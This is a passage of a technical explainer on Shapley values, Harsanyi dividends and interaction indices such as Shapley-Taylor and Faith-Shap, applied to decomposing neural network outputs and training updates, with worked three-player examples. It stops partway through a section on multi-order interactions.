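# Shapley-Value and Interaction Decompositions of Neural Network Outputs and Parameter Updates

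## Background: masked inputs, the Shapley value and a gradient step

A neural network is a function that uses many adjustable weights to turn an input, such as an image, a sentence or a row of a table, into one or more output numbers. Shapley-value and interaction decompositions write one of those numbers as a sum, with a term for each part of the input and, in richer versions, a term for each group of parts. The mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group earns together among its members. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes cooperative game theory as the de facto standard for explaining opaque models. The same sums are also useful for studying training, which changes the weights in small steps computed from derivatives. Because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, decomposing the output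 also decomposes each change to the weights.

### From a network to a game

A cooperative game consists of a finite set of players, $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$, and a value function $v$ that assigns a number $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of the players. The idea began in economics, where *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes $v(S)$ as the amount the members of $S$ can be sure of winning whatever the other players do.

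To define a game for a trained neural network and one input, we must choose the players. These are usually the input variables, such as the patches of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table, but they can also be neurons inside the network. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) surveys games whose players are training examples, dataset owners or models in an ensemble.

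The value $v(S)$ is then the network's output when only the players in $S$ are present. Most image classifiers and table models expect an input of fixed size, so the analyst cannot simply delete a patch or a column. Instead, the analyst usually replaces each absent variable with a neutral baseline value and runs the network on the resulting masked input, $x_S$. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) mentions zero as a possible baseline where zero makes sense. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses the variable's average over many samples, so a masked patch of a photograph becomes a patch of average colour. *TT-FSI* (2026) instead averages the prediction over the values that the absent variables might have taken. Different choices produce different games from the same network and input, so every number below depends on how the analyst represents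 absence.

The output also has to be a single number. A classifier produces one probability per class, and Deng and colleagues reduced these to the log-odds of the true class $y^*$:

$$v(S) = \log \frac{P(y^* \mid x_S)}{1 - P(y^* \mid x_S)}.$$

A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2, and 0.99 gives about 4.6. When a probability is near 1, a large gain in evidence barely changes it. Log-odds have no upper limit, so they are a more natural quantity to split into additive pieces. If a ten-class classifier gives every class the same probability on a fully masked image, $v(\emptyset)$ is about −2.2.

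Textbook definitions require $v(\emptyset) = 0$, but a network's output on a fully masked input is rarely zero, so we measure everything relative to $v(\emptyset)$. When no other player is present, player $i$ adds $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, the independent effect of $i$.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) describes a wide range of explanation methods through the same kind of set-up. Three choices define a method: which behaviour of the model it explains, how it removes variables, and how it condenses the results into scores. The behaviour can be the output for one input, the loss on a single example or over a whole dataset, or the variance of the output. When it is the output for one input, each new image defines a new game, even if the network stays the same.

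The number of masked inputs grows quickly, because $n$ players have $2^n$ subsets and each subset gives one masked input. In 2021, Deng and colleagues studied a table of census data with 12 columns, so each row has 4,096 masked versions, which a computer can easily run through. They also studied ImageNet photographs, which have 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels. They grouped the pixels into 16 × 16 patches and made each patch a player, but even then they could only sample from the possible subsets.

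### The Shapley value

Player $i$ in a game has a marginal contribution to each set $S$ it could join, which is the change $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ when it joins. Marginal contribution is the obvious measure of how much of the total a player accounts for, but it can differ greatly from one set to another.

Lloyd Shapley, then a doctoral student at Princeton, proposed an answer in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953). Let the players arrive one at a time in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and record what each adds on arrival. The average is the player's Shapley value. Collecting the orders in which the same set $S$ arrives before $i$ gives the usual formula:

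$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Narahari (2012) explains in *The Shapley Value* that the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede player $i$. With three players, it equals 2/6 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 for each $S$ with one member, and 2/6 when $S$ contains both other players.

The Shapley value has four properties:

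- Linearity: the values for the game $v + w$ are the values for $v$ plus the values for $w$. If the output is the sum of two networks' scores, an analyst can compute the values for each network and add them.
- Null player: if player $i$ changes nothing, so that $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i = 0$. A column that the network ignores gets no credit.
- Symmetry: if players $i$ and $j$ make the same marginal contribution to every set that contains neither, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
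- Efficiency: the values add up exactly to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the gap between the output on the full input and the output on the fully masked one.

The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties. Shapley proved this in 1953 using only three axioms, because the first implies both efficiency and the null-player property. As stated in Sobolev's *Shapley value*, the first axiom requires that if players outside some group $T$ never affect the outcome, the members of $T$ share exactly $v(T)$.

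The proof that the Shapley value is unique starts with a simple game for each non-empty group $D$, in which a set is worth 1 if it contains all of $D$ and 0 otherwise. The members of $D$ are interchangeable and the other players contribute nothing, so the axioms require that each member receive $1/|D|$ and everyone else 0. Narahari shows that these games, seven of them for three players, form a basis, meaning that every game with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. Linearity then determines the Shapley value for every game, and the members of each group split equally whatever the group produces only as a whole.

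Efficiency is the property that matters most for a decomposition, and close relatives of the Shapley value lack it. The Banzhaf value, for example, also averages marginal contributions, but it gives every subset $S$ the same weight, $1/2^{n-1}$, so its scores need not add up to the output.

However, the Shapley value is unique only for a given value function, and the axioms don't specify how to build that function from a network. Gevaert and Saeys cite earlier findings that several methods can satisfy the same axioms, which supposedly single out one method, and still contradict each other in practice.

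### A three-player example

Suppose an input has three patches, and a network's score on the eight masked versions is

$$v(\emptyset)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=2,\quad v(\{2\})=0,\quad v(\{3\})=0,$$
$$v(\{1,2\})=5,\quad v(\{1,3\})=2,\quad v(\{2,3\})=0,\quad v(\{1,2,3\})=11.$$

Three players can arrive in six orders. For instance, in the order 2, 1, 3, player 2 arrives first and adds 0, player 1 raises the score from 0 to 5, and player 3 raises it from 5 to 11.

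| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

The subset formula gives the same values. For player 1, the calculation is (2 × 2 + 1 × 5 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 11)/6 = 33/6 = 5.5. The three Shapley values add up to 11, as the efficiency property requires. The Banzhaf values for the same game are 5, 3 and 1.5, which add up to 9.5 and leave 1.5 of the output unaccounted for.

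The three Shapley values don't show how much of each player's contribution depends on the other players. Player 3 adds to the output only when players 1 and 2 are both already present. It then adds 6, which happens in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 6 × 2/6 = 2. Player 2 also has no independent effect, and its value of 3.5 comes entirely from orders in which player 1 precedes it. Player 1's value is 5.5, of which 2 is an independent effect. The players' independent effects therefore supply 2 of the total output of 11, and the other 9 comes from players being present together.

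A different game has the same Shapley values. Suppose player 1 always adds 5.5, player 2 always adds 3.5 and player 3 always adds 2, regardless of who else is present. This game has no joint effects, so its Shapley values are these same three amounts. The two games give different scores when a patch is masked. Masking only patch 3 lowers the score from 11 to 9 in the additive game, but to 5 in the original. Masking only patch 1 lowers it to 5.5 in the additive game and to 0 in the original.

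The same problem arises outside neural networks. One of the examples in Shapley's 1967 paper is a market for gloves, in which a matched pair is worth a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. If one person owns a left glove and another owns a right glove, each has a Shapley value of 50 cents, although neither could earn anything alone. This seems a fair way to divide the dollar, but it is an incomplete description of where the dollar comes from, because it gives each owner a separate value and leaves out that the dollar depends on having both gloves.

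People explaining a model often want a description of how it behaves. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* gives the example of vision-language models such as SigLIP-2, which score how well a caption fits an image. Values for single players do not capture the interactions between image patches and pieces of text. Interaction indices address this gap by assigning numbers to groups of players as well as to individuals. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) acknowledges that practitioners can also find it unclear what a Shapley value means in its original form.

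### What one training step does

So far the weights have stayed fixed. During training they move, and the rule that moves them needs only a little calculus.

A loss $L$ is a number that measures how bad the network's output is for a training example, with lower being better. Write $W$ for the list of all the network's weights. The gradient $\partial L / \partial W$ has one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

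$$\Delta W = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}.$$

The vector $\Delta W$ is the parameter update, and the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number that scales the step. In practice, training usually averages gradients over a batch of examples, and many optimisers rescale the result, but the theory uses this plain update for a single example.

If the loss depends on the weights only through the output on the full input, the chain rule splits the gradient in two:

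$$\Delta W = -\eta\,g\,\frac{\partial v(N)}{\partial W}, \qquad \text{where } g = \frac{\partial L}{\partial v(N)}.$$

Deng and colleagues (2021) used this form, as did Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*. The factor $g$ is a single number that measures how strongly the loss responds to the output. The derivative $\partial v(N)/\partial W$ is a vector with one entry for each weight in $W$, which measures how the output responds to that weight.

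Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, fits this form exactly when $v$ is the log-odds. With one correct label, the loss is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the network assigns to the true class, and its derivative with respect to the log-odds is $-(1-P)$. The update is therefore $\eta\,(1-P)\,\partial v(N)/\partial W$. The factor $1-P$ is 0.1 when the true class has probability 0.9, and 0.5 when it has probability 0.5. A small enough step raises $v(N)$ unless the gradient is zero.

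The loss depends only on $v(N)$. Ordinary training computes no masked outputs, but the same weights produce all of them, so a step that changes $v(N)$ will generally also change $v(\{1\})$, $v(\{1,2\})$ and the rest. In the three-patch example, suppose a step raises the full output from 11 to 12. It might add 1/3 to each player's independent effect, which raises the output for every masked input containing that player. Or it might add 1 only when all three patches appear together, leaving the masked outputs unchanged. In both cases the loss falls by the same amount and the Shapley values become roughly 5.83, 3.83 and 2.33, even though the network has learned something about single patches in the first case and only about their combination in the second. To tell such cases apart, we can write the output as a sum of terms, some for players alone and some for players together, and ask which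 terms a training step changes.

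## Splitting an output by the size of the interacting group

The most detailed sum of this kind has one term for every group of players, from single patches up to the whole input. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi, who used them in work on bargaining in the 1960s. Combinatorialists call them the Möbius transform of $v$. The Shapley value and all the interaction indices below are weighted sums of dividends that differ only in their weights.

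### Harsanyi dividends

A group's dividend is what remains of its output after we subtract the dividends of all its smaller subgroups. The empty group has the dividend $U(\emptyset) = v(\emptyset)$. A single player has $U(\{i\}) = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, which is its independent effect. For a pair,

$$U(\{i,j\}) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset),$$

and for a group of any size the signs alternate in the same way:

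$$U(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

In the three-patch example, patch 1 has a dividend of 2 and the other two patches have 0. Patches 1 and 2 score 5 together, which is 3 more than patch 1 scores alone, so $U(12) = 3$ (writing 12 for the group {1, 2}). The pairs 13 and 23 have dividends of 0. For all three patches, the formula gives a dividend of 11 − 5 − 2 − 0 + 2 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 6.

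A group's dividend behaves like a logical AND, because it is added to the output only when every member of the group is unmasked. A negative dividend often indicates redundancy. For example, if either of two patches alone raises the score from 0 to 4, and both together still give 4, the pair's dividend is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4.

The dividends in the example add up to 2 + 3 + 6 = 11, the full output. They also reproduce every masked output. With only patches 1 and 2 present, for instance, the sum is 2 + 3 = 5. To prove this in general, substitute the definition into the sum over all subsets $T$ of $S$ and collect the terms that contain the same $v(L)$:

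$$\sum_{T \subseteq S} U(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} v(L) \sum_{L \subseteq T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}.$$

Suppose $S$ has $r$ players that are not in $L$. Then $\binom{r}{j}$ of the sets $T$ contain exactly $j$ of them, and the inner sum is $\sum_j \binom{r}{j}(-1)^j = (1-1)^r$. This is 0 if $r$ is at least 1 and 1 if $L = S$, so only $v(S)$ remains.

Gevaert and Saeys use this result, usually called the inclusion-exclusion principle, and note that the converse also holds. Any set of numbers whose subset sums match $v$ on every masked input must be the dividends, so the value function determines the dividends uniquely.

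The dividends differ between the two training steps that left the Shapley values equal. The step that strengthens each patch separately raises each of the three single-patch dividends by 1/3. The step that strengthens only the combination raises $U(123)$ from 6 to 7 and changes no other dividend.

The dividends also give a simple measure of how large a model's interactions are. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, average the group sizes, weighting each group by the absolute value of its dividend. In the three-patch example this gives (1 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 6)/11, or about 2.4. The paper compares four kinds of classifier on four tabular datasets. A model with no interactions was nearly as accurate as the more complicated ones. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a row by looking up similar training rows, had very large interactions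 but tended to be less accurate than the interaction-free model. So large interactions don't imply a better model, nor do they imply an inscrutable one, since anyone can inspect the neighbours that decided a label.

Dividends are hard to use because there are so many of them. A table row with 12 columns has 4,095, not counting the empty group's. An interaction index usually assigns scores only to groups of up to $k$ players. With $k = 2$, the same row has 12 single scores and 66 pair scores. The indices differ in how they redistribute the contributions of larger groups.

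### How the Shapley value divides a dividend

The Shapley value is the case $k = 1$, where every dividend has to end up with single players. When player $i$ joins a set $S$, its marginal contribution is the sum of the dividends that its arrival completes, meaning those of groups that contain $i$ and otherwise only members of $S$. Player $i$ therefore collects $U(T)$ exactly when it is the last member of $T$ to arrive. In a random order each member of $T$ is equally likely to be last, so

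$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{U(T)}{|T|}.$$

Player 1 gets 2 + 3/2 + 6/3 = 5.5, player 2 gets 3/2 + 6/3 = 3.5, and player 3 gets 6/3 = 2, as in the table of arrival orders.

Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a player can take part in several interactions and still have a Shapley value of zero. For example, if $U(12) = 4$, $U(13) = -4$ and all other dividends are zero, player 1's two shares in the formula above cancel.

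### The Shapley interaction index

Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, wanted an index that would help explain why a player has a large Shapley value. Two players might each achieve little alone and a great deal together. Comparing $v(\{i,j\})$ with $v(\{i\}) + v(\{j\})$ detects this only when nobody else is present, so they also measured the pair's joint effect with other players already there. For a pair and a set $T$ of other players, the joint effect is

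$$\delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

This is the amount by which $j$'s presence changes $i$'s marginal contribution. For a larger group $S$, the joint effect is $\delta_S(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|} v(T \cup L)$. The dividend is the special case with no other players present, $U(S) = \delta_S(\emptyset)$. In the example, patches 1 and 2 have a joint effect of 3 when patch 3 is absent and 11 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 9 when it is present.

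An index has to combine these joint effects into one number, and Grabisch and Roubens derived the weights from four axioms:

- Linearity, as for the Shapley value: this makes the index a weighted sum of the masked outputs.
- Dummy: if a player adds the same amount to every set it joins, its own index is that amount, and every larger group containing it has an index of zero. Testing this on games where player $i$ is a dummy forces the weight on a set without $i$ to be minus the weight on the same set with $i$ added. The masked outputs can then enter only through the joint effects $\delta_S(T)$.
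- Symmetry: relabelling the players relabels the scores and changes nothing else. The weight on $\delta_S(T)$ can therefore depend only on the number of players in $S$, in $T$ and in the whole game.
- Recursion: the index of $S$ equals the index of $S$ without player $j$ in a game where $j$ is always present, minus its index in a game where $j$ is always absent.

Recursion reduces a group of $s$ players in a game of $n$ to a single player in a game of $n-s+1$. If single players receive their Shapley values, the weights for groups must be the Shapley weights with $n-s+1$ in place of $n$. The result is the Shapley interaction index, often shortened to SII:

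$$I_{\text{SII}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\;\delta_S(T).$$

If single players receive their Banzhaf values instead, the same axioms give the Banzhaf interaction index, which weights every $T$ equally.

For pairs in a three-player game, both weights are 1/2. Pair 12 gets (3 + 9)/2 = 6, and pairs 13 and 23 each get (0 + 6)/2 = 3. The recursion axiom also gives 8 − 2 = 6 for pair 12, because patch 1 has a Shapley value of 8 if patch 2 is always present and 2 if patch 2 is always absent.

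A third way to compute the interaction treats the pair as one player. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2020) applied this method to language and image networks in *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*. They take the Shapley value of the merged pair and subtract each member's value in a game without the other member. In the example, the merged patch 12 has a Shapley value of 8, patch 1 without patch 2 has 2, and patch 2 without patch 1 has 0, which again leaves 6. They also found that positive and negative interactions can cancel when this method treats a larger group of words as one player, so they searched for the groupings with the highest and lowest total value and reported the gap between them.

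In decision analysis, where the players are criteria for judging an option, the sign of a pair's index has a standard interpretation. Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018), in *An interaction index for multichoice games*, describe positive interaction as behaving like a minimum, so an option must satisfy both criteria, and negative interaction as behaving like a maximum, so satisfying either one is enough.

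Merging $S$ into one player also shows what happens to each dividend. The dividend of a larger group $T$ counts towards $S$ when all the other members of $T$ arrive before the merged player. There are $|T|-|S|$ of them, so the chance is $1/(|T|-|S|+1)$ and

$$I_{\text{SII}}(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{U(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}.$$

Each of the three pairs receives half of the triple's 6, so together they receive 9. The Shapley values already include that same 6, split among the single players. The Shapley values sum to 11 and the pair scores sum to 12, so adding them gives 23, while the network's output is 11.

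Larger groups inflate the total more. A dividend of 1 belonging to $t$ players gives $1/(t-1)$ to each of $t(t-1)/2$ pairs, for a pair total of $t/2$. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object to this inflation because no fixed correction factor can remove it. Grabisch and Roubens never required groups of different sizes to share one total, so the inflation isn't a mathematical mistake, but it makes the index unsuitable on its own as a decomposition of the output.

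### Three indices that add up

**k-SII.** Bordt and von Luxburg restored efficiency by keeping the Shapley interaction index for groups of the maximum size $k$ and correcting the scores of all smaller groups. They named the results n-Shapley values, while other authors write k-SII, which avoids using $n$ for two things. Their recursion starts from the Shapley values at $k = 1$ and raises $k$ one step at a time:

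$$\Phi^k(S) = \begin{cases} I_{\text{SII}}(S) & \text{if } |S| = k,\\[4pt] \Phi^{k-1}(S) + B_{k-|S|} \displaystyle\sum_{\substack{K \subseteq N \setminus S\\ |K| = k-|S|}} I_{\text{SII}}(S \cup K) & \text{if } |S| < k. \end{cases}$$

The coefficients $B_1 = -\tfrac12$, $B_2 = \tfrac16$ and so on are the Bernoulli numbers, a classical sequence that makes the scores add up to the total. For $k = 2$, each player's score is its Shapley value minus half the index of every pair that contains it. Player 1 gets 5.5 − (6 + 3)/2 = 1, player 2 gets 3.5 − (6 + 3)/2 = −1, and player 3 gets 2 − (3 + 3)/2 = −1. These scores and the pair scores of 6, 3 and 3 add up to 11.

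Raising $k$ to 3 subtracts 3 (half of the triple's 6) from each pair's score and adds 1 (a sixth of the 6) to each single player's score. The pairs' scores become 3, 0 and 0 and the single players' scores become 2, 0 and 0, so the scores now equal the dividends. This happens in any game when $k$ reaches the number of players.

**Shapley-Taylor.** The index of Dhamdhere and colleagues leaves every group smaller than $k$ with its own dividend. Groups of exactly $k$ players absorb everything larger. To score one of these groups, put the players in a random order, let $T$ be the players who come before every member of the group, and average $\delta_S(T)$ over all orders:

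$$I_{\text{ST}}(S) = \begin{cases} U(S) & \text{if } |S| < k,\\[4pt] \displaystyle\frac{k}{n}\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1} \delta_S(T) & \text{if } |S| = k. \end{cases}$$

Five axioms uniquely determine this index. Linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency extend the Shapley axioms to groups. Under the new axiom, interaction distribution, if a game's output comes entirely from one group acting together, then that group's proper subgroups with fewer than $k$ players receive nothing. The proof of uniqueness follows the one for the Shapley value. In a game whose only non-zero dividend belongs to a group of $t \ge k$ players, the new axiom gives nothing to subgroups with fewer than $k$ players, and the other axioms then split the dividend equally among the $\binom{t}{k}$ subgroups of size $k$.

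In the example with $k = 2$, the single players' scores stay at 2, 0 and 0. Each pair receives a third of the triple's 6, so the pair scores are 3 + 2 = 5, 0 + 2 = 2 and 0 + 2 = 2. The total is again 11.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tried the index on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In a review promising that whodunit fans "won't be disappointed", the interaction that captures the negation accounted for 0.778 of the total change in score. In a random forest that predicts Boston house prices, most pairs of variables with strong interactions were substitutes. For example, when two variables each lowered the predicted price, their interaction raised it. The researchers suspect this happens because the variables are correlated.

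**Faith-Shap.** Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, started from a different property of the Shapley value, which is that it gives the best additive approximation to the game under a particular weighted least-squares criterion. They kept the criterion and let the approximation include groups of up to $k$ players. The scores $E(T)$ minimise

$$\sum_{S} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le k} E(T)\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

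while matching $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(N)$ exactly. Tsai and colleagues proved that among all indices of this least-squares type, only this one satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. They see the recursion and interaction distribution axioms as less natural requirements, which earlier researchers added mainly to obtain uniqueness.

With three players, all six partly masked inputs have the same weight. The best fit with $k = 2$ has single scores of 1, −1 and −1 and pair scores of 6, 3 and 3, the same as k-SII. We can compare the fits by adding up the scores of all groups present in each masked input:

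| Patches present | Network output | Sum of Faith-Shap scores | Sum of Shapley-Taylor scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Faith-Shap is off by 1 on all six partly masked inputs, so its squared errors sum to 6. Shapley-Taylor is exact when one patch is present but off by 2 when two are present, so its squared errors sum to 12.

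### Why the indices disagree

The indices differ in the example only because the triple has a dividend of 6, which scores for singles and pairs alone cannot represent. If that dividend were zero, all three efficient indices would return the dividends 2, 0, 0 for the singles and 3, 0, 0 for the pairs. Bordt and von Luxburg proved more generally that k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap coincide when a model contains no interaction among more than $k$ variables.

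Their theorem requires either that the variables be independent or that the analyst remove a variable by averaging over its values without regard to the others. Suppose a model adds two columns that are always equal and average zero. In a row where both contain 5, the output is 10. If we average over an absent column's values without regard to the other column, each column contributes 5 and the pair's dividend is 0. If we instead replace the absent column by its likely values given the other, one column alone also gives 10 and the pair's dividend is −10, so the additive model appears to contain an interaction.

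When larger interactions do exist, the indices for pairs differ in which contexts they emphasise. Suppose each of the other players is present with probability $p$. In the example, the expected joint effect of patches 1 and 2 is then $3 + 6p$. The dividend is its value at $p = 0$, and the indices are averages over $p$ from 0 to 1 with different weights:

| Index ($k = 2$) | Weight on $p$ | Score of pair 12 | Pair's share of a four-player dividend | Single player's share |
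|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | 1 | 6 | 1/3 | −1/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | $2(1-p)$ | 5 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | $6p(1-p)$ | 6 | 3/10 | −1/5 |

Shapley-Taylor gives most weight to inputs where few other players are present, Faith-Shap gives most weight to half-masked inputs, and k-SII weights all values of $p$ equally. The weights of k-SII and Faith-Shap are both symmetric around one half, so both indices give the same average for $3 + 6p$. With four or more players, the expected joint effect can be nonlinear in $p$, so these two indices can also differ, as the last two columns of the table show.

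### What counts as an independent effect

Player 2's single score is 3.5 under the Shapley value, 0 under Shapley-Taylor and −1 under k-SII and Faith-Shap. A phrase such as "player 2's own contribution" could refer to any of these scores.

The zero is patch 2's independent effect, which an analyst can check by running the network once with patch 2 alone and once with everything masked. The 3.5 consists entirely of shares in interactions. The −1 is a correction, because k-SII and Faith-Shap both raise the pairs 12 and 23 by 3 each to account for the triple interaction, and the single scores have to fall to compensate. The −1 does not mean that patch 2 alone lowers the score.

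This matters when the scores change during training. If a training step raises only $U(123)$ from 6 to 7, the single-player scores of k-SII and Faith-Shap with $k = 2$ each fall by 1/6, although no output with only one patch present has changed. The single-player dividends and Shapley-Taylor scores do not change. One therefore needs dividends or Shapley-Taylor scores to claim that training has changed the network's independent effects.

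Dhamdhere and colleagues raise a similar objection to corrected single scores. In their example, three players each add 1 and the three together add a further $c$. The k-SII score of each player is then $1 - c/6$, which is negative for $c$ above 6 even though every player helps. (They print the score as $1 - c/3$, but their own formula gives $c/6$.)

Tsai and colleagues argue for Faith-Shap over Shapley-Taylor with a game of 11 workers. A lone worker produces nothing, and a team of $s \ge 2$ workers produces $s$ units minus a loss of $p$ for every pair in the team. With $p = 0.1$, Shapley-Taylor gives each worker a score of 0 and each pair a positive score, although extra colleagues get in each other's way. With $p = 0.2$, it gives every worker and every pair a score of 0. Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 in both cases and each pair −0.091 or −0.191, which is close to the one unit per worker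 and the loss of $p$ per pair in the game's definition.

I think both sides are right, but about different questions. The 0.95 summarizes well what a worker adds to a typical team, while 0 correctly describes a worker alone. The example also shows a weakness of dividends, since they can make a simple threshold look like a very complicated set of interactions. The rule that one worker achieves nothing changes only 11 of the 2,048 outputs, yet it creates dividends for groups of every larger size: −3 for each triple, 4 for each group of four, and so on up to −11 for the whole team.

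### Negative interactions and undervalued players

*Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* (Chang, Lee and Choi, 2025) argues that the efficiency axiom causes problems. It rewrites a player's Shapley value as the player's independent effect plus a weighted sum of its joint effects with every other player in every context. If all these joint effects are non-negative, cooperation never lowers a player's Shapley value. Neural networks usually have some negative joint effects, which do lower it.

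Their main example has eight players, each either present (1) or absent (0):

$$f = \max(x_1, x_2, x_3, 4x_4) + \max(6x_5, 6x_6, 6x_7, 7x_8).$$

Player 8 can produce 7 alone and player 4 only 4, yet their Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.25. Player 8's value is lower because three other players can do nearly the same job. Saturation in a sigmoid function has a similar effect, since a strong input adds little if another strong input has already pushed the output near its ceiling. Chang and colleagues propose to keep the positive joint effects, set the negative ones to zero and give up efficiency. Their rule gives player 8 a score of 7 and player 4 a score of 4.

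These are the two players' independent effects. So are the scores they report for their sigmoid example, since every joint effect involving those players is negative or zero and the rule removes them all. A decomposition with interaction terms already contains these numbers. Player 8's dividends are 7 alone; −6 with each of players 5, 6 and 7; 6 in each of three triples; and −6 in the group of four. Its Shapley value is 7 − 9 + 6 − 1.5 = 2.5. This value accounts for every dividend, but it combines a strong independent effect and a lot of redundancy into a single number.

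The Shapley ranking is still right for some purposes. Masking player 4 in the full input lowers the output by 3, while masking player 8 lowers it by only 1, so someone who wants to know what the output currently depends on should rank player 4 higher.

Scores under the new rule do not generally add up to the output. In this example, the eight scores total 32 and the output is 11, so they cannot serve as parts of the output or of its gradient. Chang and colleagues also warn that dropping negative interactions could misrepresent some variables in regression problems, where a decrease in the output is meaningful. Their criticism is a good reason not to report Shapley values alone, but it is a weaker objection to efficiency in a decomposition that lists the interactions separately.

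### What one number per group can represent

Researchers commonly read a positive pair score as synergy, where the players need each other, and a negative one as redundancy. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) make the more general objection that one signed number cannot also separate these two from a player's unique contribution.

Their proof uses three-way XOR, a model with three binary inputs that outputs 1 if an odd number of them equal 1 and 0 otherwise. They replace an absent input with a random bit. If any input is missing, the average output is 1/2 whatever the others are. All single and pair dividends are therefore zero, and the triple's dividend is +1/2 or −1/2 depending on the input.

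The Shapley interaction index assigns half of this to each pair, which gives ±1/4. A reader could mistake these scores for pairwise synergy or redundancy, which the model doesn't contain. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of zero when the maximum group size $k$ is at least 3, so a reader who looks only at pairs sees no interaction. With $k = 2$, they give ±1/6 and ±1/4 respectively.

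Aghilar and colleagues instead give each variable three numbers, based on how much it reduces the prediction error in different contexts. Its uniqueness is the smallest reduction in any context. Its redundancy is the reduction it achieves alone minus that minimum, and its synergy is the largest reduction in any context minus the reduction it achieves alone. In the XOR model, each input has uniqueness 0, redundancy 0 and synergy 1/2. They report that their method, applied to small networks trained on XOR data, recovered interaction magnitudes up to 411 times larger than those from the pair scores.

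For XOR, though, the limitation comes from stopping at pairs. The triple's dividend is a single number that records the structure exactly. The output doesn't change until all three inputs are present, and then it moves by 1/2. Aghilar and colleagues note that their theorem concerns this model and is not a universal impossibility result. Their scores have a different limitation because they don't divide up a total. The three synergies add up to 3/2, but knowing all three inputs reduces the expected error by only 1/2.

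The objection has more force against indices that average over contexts. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a majority vote among three players, where the output is 1 if at least two are present. When the third player is absent, the other two are both needed, so their joint effect is +1. When the third player is present, either of the two is enough, so their joint effect is −1. The Shapley interaction index averages these effects to zero for every pair, the same value it gives two players who never interact. The dividends distinguish the two cases, with 1 for each pair and −2 for the triple, but the −2 is hard to interpret without knowing that it corrects the three pairs' total of 3 down to an output of 1. It would be more direct to report the pair's +1 and −1 separately, according to how many other players are present.

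## Splitting an output by the size of the context around a pair

Multi-order interactions average a pair's joint effects only over contexts of one size, so the +1 and −1 in the majority vote no longer cancel. *Technical Note* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined these interactions for pairs of input variables. Later research on which interactions are easy for networks to learn builds on that definition.

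### Holding the context size fixed

The context of a pair of players $i$ and $j$ is a set $S$ of other players. The joint effect $\delta_{ij}(S)$ defined earlier usually appears in this literature as $\Delta v(i,j,S)$. It is player $i$'s marginal contribution when $j$ and the members of $S$ are present, minus its marginal contribution when only the members of $S$ are.

The multi-order interaction is its average over all contexts with exactly $m$ members, where $m$ runs from 0 to $n-2$:

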